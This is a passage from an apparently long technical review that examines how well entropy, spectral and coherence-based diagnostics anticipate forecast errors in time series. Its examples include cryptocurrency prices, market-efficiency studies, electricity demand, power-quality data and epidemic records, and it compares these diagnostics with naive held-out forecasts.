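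Puoti and colleagues accept this. They write that additional variables "can significantly improve the forecasting accuracy" of cryptocurrency models. These include past variables, such as technical indicators and related series, and future variables, such as scheduled events and macroeconomic forecasts. Future variables are harder to obtain and may add uncertainty if someone has to forecast them first. They did not test either group, and in their review of earlier work they warn that outside variables may have made some models look better than they were.

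Some of these variables are technical indicators calculated only from past prices. They contain no information beyond those prices, so they cannot help to forecast the increments of a true random walk.

A series that moves with the price on the same day may not help to forecast it either. Pinto, Pires and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptocurrency Time Series on the Binary Complexity-Entropy Plane* that the daily rises and falls of the token Fetch.ai had a correlation of 0.81 with those of Bitcoin in 2021. A forecaster can use this correlation only if one of the two moves first, or if a good forecast of Bitcoin is available.

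### What the forecasting contest adds

The best statistical models were only as accurate as repeating the last value. This is stronger evidence that the prices cannot be forecast than their resemblance to noise, because it comes from comparing forecasts directly and requires no assumption about the process behind the prices. AutoARIMA could have used any substantial linear dependence between daily changes, but its average error one day ahead was the same as that from repeating the last value.

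The neural networks' failures are much less informative. The LSTM's one-day error for Bitcoin was 99.8% with three years of training data and 99.9% with one year or six months. A forecast of zero dollars would have an error of 100%. For XRP, the same kind of network had errors between 2.1% and 2.4%. XRP traded below one dollar in the test period and Bitcoin at tens of thousands, and Puoti and colleagues had not rescaled the prices. The unit in which a price is quoted does not affect a forecast's percentage error, so a network that works for XRP but outputs prices near zero for Bitcoin has probably failed to train. The LSTM's average error of 53% is therefore not evidence of how predictable the market is.

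Random forests have a different problem with price levels. They average values from the training data, so they can't forecast a price outside the range of those values. Their one-day error was a fifth higher than that of repeating the last value, and in the three-year window their 30-day error for Binance Coin was 25%, compared with 7%. Testing them on increments would have been fairer.

N-BEATS did train, but its one-day error was 45% higher than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. This is consistent with a flexible model fitting noise in a short record. The result doesn't rule out that another flexible model could do better.

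The similar results of the statistical models don't rule out modest gains in accuracy. Puoti and colleagues judged the differences insignificant because the standard deviations of the errors overlapped, but those standard deviations mostly measure how much the currencies differ from one another. Comparing two models' errors on the same days would be a more sensitive test. For XRP, one of the smoothing models lowered the one-day error from 2.105% to 2.070% with three years of training data. This relative reduction of 1.7% could be real or due to chance.

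A test period of about 180 days could not settle this question. If daily increments are roughly Gaussian and a model accounts for a share R² of their variance, its expected advantage in squared error over n days is about √(n·R²)/2 standard errors. With 180 days, the advantage reaches two standard errors only when R² is about 9%. With an R² of 1%, reaching that level would take about 1,600 days.

Five currencies provide more information than one, but less than five times as much, since their prices move together. Using three training windows adds little, because the test days are the same each time. For forecasts 30 days ahead, the test period holds only about six intervals that don't overlap, too few to detect the slow return to the mean in the earlier example.

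The errors from using the last value as the forecast also grew faster than they would for a Gaussian random walk. By the square-root rule, a one-day error of 1.64% implies 8.96% after 30 days, but the actual error was 11.22%, or 25% more. Persistent increments could explain this, but so could two more ordinary features of the data. Large daily moves are more common than in a Gaussian series, which lowers the average absolute error at one day relative to longer horizons, and Bitcoin rose strongly in the last months of 2023. Still, this growth in errors differs from that of Brownian noise, and neither the plane nor the spectral plot showed the difference.

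### Market efficiency on the plane

A similar inference has a longer history in research on market efficiency, the idea that prices already reflect all available information. *Forbidden patterns, permutation entropy and stock market inefficiency* (2009) reports that less efficient markets have more missing patterns and a lower permutation entropy. In *Complexity-entropy causality plane*, Zunino, Zanin and colleagues (2010) used complexity and entropy together to distinguish stock markets by their stage of development. In *Commodity predictability analysis with a permutation information theory approach*, Zunino, Tabak and colleagues (2011) extended the method to commodities and described Brownian motion as only a first approximation for their prices. *Efficiency and credit ratings* (2015) applies the method to bonds.

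These studies place the ideal market at the white-noise corner. That is correct for returns but not for prices, because a perfectly efficient price would lie at the Brownian point. *Crude oil market and geopolitical events* (2017) computes H and C for daily oil prices at D = 4 and compares them with shuffled copies. If the prices themselves are shuffled, the copies are white noise, and even an efficient market's prices will differ from them.

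DeFord and Moore developed their random-walk reference partly in reply to this work. They applied it to six American shares and the S&P 500 from 2002 to 2017, with 3,777 daily values for each. Apple was furthest from a random walk, while General Electric, Coca-Cola and UPS were close to one. The permutation entropy of the price changes separated the shares much less clearly.

They also found that runs of three rises and runs of three falls were both more common than they would be if steps were independent, which they interpreted as momentum. A change in the probability of a rise partway through the record would have the same effect. If a share rises on 60% of days in one half of the record and 50% in the other, with independent days throughout, three rises in a row occur 17.1% of the time, compared with the 16.6% expected from the overall rate of 55%. Runs of three falls are also more common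 than the overall rate implies. A trader in such a market could profit from the length of a run only by using it as a clue to which half the market was in.

Two studies of cryptocurrencies compared returns, or the signs of returns, with shuffled data. Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro (2019), in *Clustering patterns in efficiency and the coming-of-age of the cryptocurrency market*, measured H and C for the daily returns of 437 currencies in sliding 500-day windows, with D = 4. They called a currency efficient in a window if H and C both fell within the middle 95% of the values for shuffled returns. Bitcoin passed in about 85% of windows. About 37% of the currencies passed in more than 80% of their windows, and 20% passed in fewer than 20% of theirs. Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with a currency's market value.

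Sigaki and colleagues expect a currency that usually passes the test to be robust against profitable trading strategies. A window of 500 days is too short to support that expectation. If each return is 0.15 times the previous one plus a Gaussian shock, the series has a long-run H of 0.9991 at D = 3, well above the 5% limit of 0.995 for 500 windows. Yet a linear forecast would remove 2.25% of the variance, enough to interest a trader with low costs. Failing the test doesn't prove that returns can be forecast either, because changing volatility and repeated prices can also cause a failure.

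Pinto and colleagues recorded only whether each of 47 currencies rose each day from August 2021 to November 2024. They counted how often each of the 256 possible eight-day sequences occurred, calculated an entropy and a complexity from these frequencies, and ranked the currencies by their distance from white noise on the entropy-complexity plane. In tests with 1,000 shuffled copies, only Shiba Inu was significantly inefficient.

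The ranking of the other 46 currencies mostly reflects chance. A record of this length contains about 1,180 overlapping sequences, and a fair coin would have an average entropy of about 0.98 under the usual correction for short records. Bitcoin's entropy was 0.983, and the other currencies apart from Shiba Inu ranged from 0.964 to 0.983. Pinto and colleagues attribute the high positions of Hedera, Fetch.ai and Avalanche to the design of their technology, but chance alone could produce differences this small.

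Shiba Inu's entropy of 0.663 is far too low to be due to chance, but it may not mean that traders could exploit the market. One unit costs a few thousandths of a cent, so rounding in the price data could produce many days without a recorded change, which all count as days without a rise.

Pinto and colleagues also list ten earlier studies that disagree about whether cryptocurrency markets are efficient. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of period and sampling interval. One study found Bitcoin inefficient over its whole sample but efficient in the later part, and another found more inefficiency in prices sampled every 15 minutes than in daily prices.

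A market can also depart from Gaussian Brownian noise without being inefficient because, as Mateos Roig and colleagues point out, the efficient-market hypothesis does not require Gaussian returns. They took returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices over intervals of 2, 5 and 60 minutes, shuffled them to destroy any dependence, and summed them into walks. At D = 4, the patterns in these walks matched those in simulated walks with heavy-tailed steps better than those in walks with Gaussian steps. For example, pattern 1432 (a large rise followed by two smaller falls) becomes more frequent when very large steps are common. Nobody could forecast the increments of the shuffled walks from their past, yet a comparison with Gaussian Brownian noise would show a difference in a long enough record.

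## How well the diagnostics anticipate forecast errors

Researchers can test a diagnostic by computing it on many series, forecasting each one, and checking whether the series that looked hardest to predict had the largest errors. They usually summarise the result as a correlation. Published values range from about 0 to more than 0.9, and much of this spread comes from how each study measured the errors. It also matters whether the diagnostic used only data from before the forecast, since that is all an analyst has when deciding whether to build a model.

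### Early results for permutation entropy

Garland and colleagues recorded how many instructions a processor completed per clock cycle while it ran three programs: a four-line program that fills a matrix, a compiler, and a linear algebra routine. They ran each program 15 times and split the linear algebra records by eye into six stretches each, which gave 120 series. They compared weighted permutation entropy, which gives more weight to patterns with larger fluctuations, with the accuracy of four forecasting methods: the last value, the mean, an ARIMA model (a standard linear method), and a method that finds similar stretches in the past and repeats what followed them.

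In the study, entropy was correlated with the accuracy of "an appropriate predictor". This is a weaker claim than a correlation with the accuracy of any given model, because it depends on choosing a method that suits the series. On the most complex series, the last value and the mean often did better than the two sophisticated methods. If the 15 runs of each kind behave alike, the study has only eight independent points, and a correlation must then exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

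The most practical result is that if a method forecasts a low-entropy series badly, the series probably contains structure that the method can't use. Another method is then worth trying.

Pennekamp and colleagues extended the idea to simulations and 461 ecological records, and found that series with higher permutation entropy tended to have larger forecast errors. The researchers linked departures from this relationship to data quality and to how nonlinear the dynamics were, so measurement problems could explain why models forecast some of the series worse than expected from their entropy.

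### Electricity demand

Permutation entropy did far worse in a much larger test. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used DLinear, a simple linear model, to forecast the 321 hourly electricity series in a standard benchmark. They correlated the model's errors with three entropy measures and with their own new measure, the coherence bound.

| Measure | 96 hours ahead | 192 hours | 336 hours | 720 hours |
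|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Weighted permutation entropy | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sample entropy | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coherence bound | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

(Sample entropy measures how often stretches that resemble each other still do so one step later.)

To calculate the coherence bound for one test case, Feng and colleagues:

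1. take the history that the model sees and the future that it has to forecast, and subtract the mean of each;
2. estimate the power spectrum of both parts with Welch's method;
3. calculate the squared coherence γ² at each frequency, which is the share of the future's power that a fixed linear filter could reproduce from the history;
4. add up the power that the filter could not reproduce, and add the squared difference between the two means.

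Steps 1 to 4 require the actual future values. An analyst can therefore use the bound to grade how hard a case was once the outcome is known, but not to decide beforehand whether to build a model.

The bound has another advantage over the entropies because it is in the same units as the squared error, whereas the entropies ignore scale. Suppose the test cases are stretches of white noise with different variances. Each has an R² of 0 and an H of 1. The squared error of the best forecast equals the variance, and the bound is proportional to it. The bound would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the error, and H would not correlate with it at all, even though all the cases are equally unpredictable.

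Dividing each error by the variance of the future values removes this advantage. Datasets that scored as more predictable still tended to have smaller errors. Predictability, calculated from the bound as a share of variance, was 0.75 to 0.83 for the electricity data, and the normalised error, averaged over five models, was 0.36 to 0.43. For a set of weather measurements, predictability was 0.23 to 0.35 and the error was 2.0 to 2.8. But the relationship can fail within a single dataset. For transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, predictability fell from 0.59 to 0.27 as the horizon grew from 96 to 336 steps, while the normalised error also fell, from 1.32 to 1.19.

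Models can achieve errors below the bound, despite its name. At 96 hours, the five models had an average squared error of 0.166 on the electricity data, well below the bound of 0.239. The bound uses only a single stretch of history, while the models had learned daily and weekly patterns from the full training set.

Grading cases afterwards is still useful for comparing models. On one set of hourly transformer data, most models had nearly the same average error, but when Feng and colleagues sorted the cases by predictability, the neural network TimesNet did better on the hard cases and DLinear was more competitive on the easy ones.

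### Percentage errors and the level of a series

Feistel and colleagues tested whether features calculated from past data could anticipate forecast errors in 2,807 weekly power-quality series. They calculated nine features from two years of training data, forecast the next 36 weeks with eight models, and used rank correlations to compare the features with the errors. They singled out SVD entropy and the crest factor as the most informative of the nine, which also included permutation entropy, weighted permutation entropy and spectral entropy.

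For all eight models, percentage errors had correlations of at least 0.76 with SVD entropy and at least 0.68 with the crest factor. SVD entropy treats each run of three successive values as a point in space. It is near 0 if the points lie almost along one line through the origin, and near 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. The crest factor is the largest absolute value in the series divided by the series' root mean square, so spikes raise it.

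Both features had only weak correlations with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. (The study lists a normalised root mean squared error among both the strong and the weak correlations, so the clear contrast is between percentage errors and MASE.)

The level of the series could explain much of this contrast. As Feistel and colleagues define them, neither feature removes the mean. Take two series of independent Gaussian values, both with a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 100, and forecast each with its mean:

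| | Mean of 10 | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SVD entropy | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Crest factor over 105 weeks | about 1.25 | about 1.03 |
| Average percentage error | 8% | 0.8% |
| MASE | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Permutation entropy | 1 | 1 |
| R² | 0% | 0% |

Both series are white noise, so past values are useless for forecasting either one. SVD entropy, the crest factor and percentage error still make the second look more predictable, because all three fall when the fluctuations are small relative to the level. MASE and permutation entropy are the same for both. SVD entropy and percentage error can therefore be highly correlated across series that don't differ in how much a model could learn from their past.

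A grid operator may still want this information. If a harmonic voltage barely moves, a forecast of it will be close enough for planning whether or not its small fluctuations are predictable. Feistel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the chance of a poor forecast, defined as a percentage error above 25%. The chance exceeds 60% when SVD entropy is above 0.2 and the crest factor is above 2, and it exceeds 80% whenever SVD entropy is above 0.3. An analyst who wants to know whether a better model would help needs a scaled error instead, which these two features do little to predict.

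### Seasonal cycles

Spectral measures have done better than permutation entropy where series contain strong cycles. In *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated a version of Goerg's Ω for 28 datasets from a public benchmark. Ω is high when a few frequencies hold most of the power. Its rank correlation with the published percentage errors of 51 models was −0.65, so datasets with a higher Ω tended to have smaller errors.

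The reported p-value for this correlation is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A correlation of this size would need about 170 independent points to reach that value, and there were only 28 datasets. With 28 points the p-value would be about 0.0002, which is still convincing. However, the researchers calculated Ω from each full dataset, including the part that the models had to forecast, because the split between training and test data was not public. In smaller experiments they used only the data before each forecast. The correlations were −0.68 for hourly power generation, −0.75 for road traffic and −0.38 for heart rates, but the test series in each case came from only three levels of spectral entropy.

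Ordinal patterns can miss a cycle that the spectrum picks up. For example, an hourly series might be a sine wave with a period of 24 hours and an amplitude of 1, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecaster who knows the cycle can remove two-thirds of the variance at any horizon. The cycle appears in the spectrum as a single tall peak, and the discrete version of Ω is about 0.6 for a record of 1,000 values. But the wave moves by at most 0.26 from one hour to the next, so noise determines most of the rank orders, and H at D = 3 and τ = 1 is 0.998, almost exactly the value for white noise. A lag of several hours would reveal more of the cycle. Electricity demand has strong daily and weekly cycles, which may partly explain why permutation entropy did so badly on it.

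Accounting for amplitude also helped in the electricity test, where weighted permutation entropy had higher correlations with forecast error than the unweighted version at every horizon. It was still a weak guide, partly because it weights each window only relative to others in the same series and so, like the unweighted version, ignores the overall scale.

Wang and colleagues also propose using Ω to choose a type of model. When Ω was above 0.5, large forecasting models pretrained on other data and applied without any fitting had errors 20% to 60% lower than statistical and other neural models. The advantage disappeared when Ω was below 0.4. This is a shaky rule for choosing models, because the rank correlation between Ω and the advantage over statistical models was only −0.23, which is not significant with 28 datasets, and the statistical models did nearly 50% better in one dataset with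 an Ω of 0.66. In Wang and colleagues' own smaller experiments, DLinear's advantage over a large language model adapted for forecasting tended to grow as Ω rose.

High correlations can also come from comparing groups instead of individual series. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.9 in magnitude between spectral predictability and percentage error in retail sales data from the M5 forecasting competition. The paper compares four levels of aggregation, from single products up to total sales, by day and by week. For daily data, the average predictability score rose from 0.25 for single products to 0.37 for total sales. Adding up products cancels much of their separate noise. For 100 similar products with independent errors, the percentage error of the total is a tenth of that of one product. The result confirms that totals are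 easier to forecast than their parts, but a shop that wants to rank its products needs the correlation among individual products.

### One score and many horizons

Spectral entropy and permutation entropy each give a series a single score that ignores the forecast horizon. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) replaces the single score with a profile that shows how much knowing the past could reduce the expected logarithmic loss at each horizon. An analyst can then model only the horizons where the profile exceeds a useful threshold.

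Shu and Lampos compared their own measure, MAPS, with the performance of a neural network. MAPS is based on whether similar past stretches of a series were followed by similar values over the chosen horizon. They calculated it from training data and tested the network on later data. The network forecast an atmospheric temperature at 20 locations, and they scored it by the correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes.

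Across the 20 locations, MAPS had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 with the network's performance, depending on the horizon, the length of history and the number of variables. Goerg's measure had the same range, while plain spectral entropy had correlations of 0.46 to 0.85. The comparison did not include permutation entropy. Seasonal variation probably explains much of the high correlations. Where summers and winters differ greatly, the spectrum has a strong annual peak, and even a forecast that only follows the season correlates well with the outcome.

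When the horizon and the length of history varied within one location, MAPS's correlation with the network's performance averaged 0.96, and 0.83 for rates of influenza-like illness. Goerg's measure and spectral entropy stayed constant as the performance changed, so they could not track it.

### Predictability that changes over time

All the advance tests assume that the future will be about as predictable as the past. Samuel Scarpino and Giovanni Petri measured the predictability of epidemics as 1 − H and showed that it can vary a great deal. In their analysis of weekly measles cases in Texas from 1927 to 1965, as described by Xu and colleagues, H in a sliding 52-week window was sometimes closer to that of a sine wave with faint noise and sometimes closer to that of white noise. Across nine diseases, 1 − H was close to 1 in short records and fell as the records grew longer. Xu and colleagues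 caution that a value of 1 − H has no clear meaning on its own and is informative only in comparison with other values.

Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, found the same decline in weekly records of COVID-19 hospital admissions and of the virus in wastewater, for five Virginia health regions and the whole state. They concluded that longer histories do not necessarily help with forecasting, and used windows of 10 to 16 weeks. But small-sample bias could produce this decline on its own, so the decline does not prove that old data are no longer useful. At D = 4, a 12-week record has only nine four-week windows, so H cannot exceed ln 9/ln 24, or 0.69, and 1 − H is at least 0.31 even for white noise. With 52 weeks, 1 − H for white noise averages about 0.07.

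Smoothing the wastewater signal raised its 1 − H, but smoothing pure noise does the same. The forecasts provide better evidence because their target was the original number of hospital admissions. During surges, 95% intervals for admissions four weeks ahead contained the outcome 66% of the time for a model that used smoothed wastewater data, compared with 43% for an ARIMA model of admissions alone. The wastewater data helped, although both models' intervals were too narrow.

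The wastewater series had a lower 1 − H than the admissions series, yet it improved the forecasts of admissions. A series that is hard to forecast from its own past can still provide early information about another series, so a low 1 − H is no reason to leave it out of a model.

Feng and colleagues use the term "predictability drift" for changes over time in how hard a series is to forecast. In one series of transformer readings, the errors of two quite different models rose sharply when the history could explain a smaller share of the future. Averaging the errors over a whole test period hides these rises. Calculating the share explained requires the future values, so an analyst could use it as a warning only if hard periods last long enough for the latest completed forecast to indicate how hard the next one will be.

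Sudden breaks are worse, because the earlier data contain no sign of them. One harmonic voltage studied by Feistel and colleagues had an SVD entropy of 0.09 and a crest factor of 1.88, both low enough to suggest a reliable forecast. But the percentage error was 101%, because the structure of the series changed after the training period. They often saw this in the higher-order voltage harmonics, and they suggest that a large gap between expected and actual accuracy can alert engineers to a change in the grid.

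Shu and Lampos deliberately created a similar problem by training a model on one location's weather and testing it on another's, for 100 pairs of locations. They then compared the model's performance with predictability scores calculated with and without the test data.

| Measure | Training data only | Training and test data |
|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Goerg's measure | 0.11 | 0.52 |
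| Mutual information | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Spectral entropy | −0.10 | 0.53 |

With 100 pairs, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so none of the scores in the first column was useful. Applying a model to another place is a harsher test than forecasting the same series a little further ahead, but it shows that a diagnostic can fail completely when the new data differ from the old.

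### Naive forecasts on held-out data

An analyst who wants to know how hard a series is to forecast can also just forecast it. Repeating the last value, or the value from the same season a year earlier, requires no training and takes no longer than calculating an entropy. A basic screen would be to:

1. hold back the most recent part of the record;
2. forecast it with the mean, the last value, the last seasonal value and one simple linear model, using only earlier data;
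3. score the forecasts at each horizon of interest, with the loss that matters for the decision;
4. repeat this from several starting dates, to see how much the errors vary.

Comparing forecast errors settles the questions of scale, season and horizon that made the diagnostics give conflicting results. If the seasonal forecast has a much smaller error than the mean, the cycle is worth modelling. If the linear model beats all three naive forecasts (the mean, the last value and the seasonal forecast), the series has structure that a model can use. If the linear model only matches the last value, as in the cryptocurrency contest, the increments contain little linear structure.

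Simple forecasts did well in the one direct comparison with diagnostics. Shu and Lampos simulated six processes whose true predictability they could calculate at each horizon. The correlation with true predictability was 0.85 for a score based on the last-value forecast, 0.92 for the performance of a ridge regression (a basic linear model) and 0.96 for MAPS. Spectral entropy and Goerg's measure did poorly on series without strong cycles. The last-value score was often too low at long horizons, where other forecasts do better.

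Wang and colleagues defend diagnostics as a way to save time, since Ω takes seconds to calculate, whereas training and comparing many models can take days. They recommend filtering candidates with Ω first and then validating those that remain. This is a good reason to calculate Ω before training dozens of models, but not a reason to prefer it to naive forecasts, which are just as quick. A fair test would check whether the diagnostic adds anything to them. In the power-quality study, for example, the first training year could serve as a forecast of the second, which would give 53 errors for each series before the test period begins. If those errors predicted the later ones as well as SVD entropy did, an operator would not need SVD entropy. The seasonal forecast is a strong competitor in that study, since only two of the other seven models had a lower average error.

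The κ index shows why the choice of naive forecast matters. The economist Mak Kaboudan compared a model's squared error on a series with its error on a shuffled copy, and defined κ as 1 minus the ratio of the two. According to Xu and colleagues, a random walk scored 0.875, which makes it look highly predictable. Shuffling turns the walk into something like white noise with the same wide range of values, so even repeating the last value looks like an excellent forecast by comparison. A later version, which takes the square root of the ratio and averages over short stretches, gave 0.140. The square root alone would only have lowered the score to about 0.65, so most of the remaining drop must come from the short stretches, in which a random walk covers a narrower range. Dividing the model's error by the error of a last-value forecast instead would give a random walk of any length a score of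 0, apart from sampling error.

Held-out forecasts can also mislead, because a failure may reflect the method rather than the series. On the logistic map, neither the last value nor a linear model would beat the mean, so an analyst who ran only these forecasts would conclude that the series is unpredictable. Its ordinal patterns, however, show that the values are not independent. Under Garland and colleagues' rule, the analyst would next try a nonlinear method, and even a simple search for similar past values would forecast the map's next step almost exactly.
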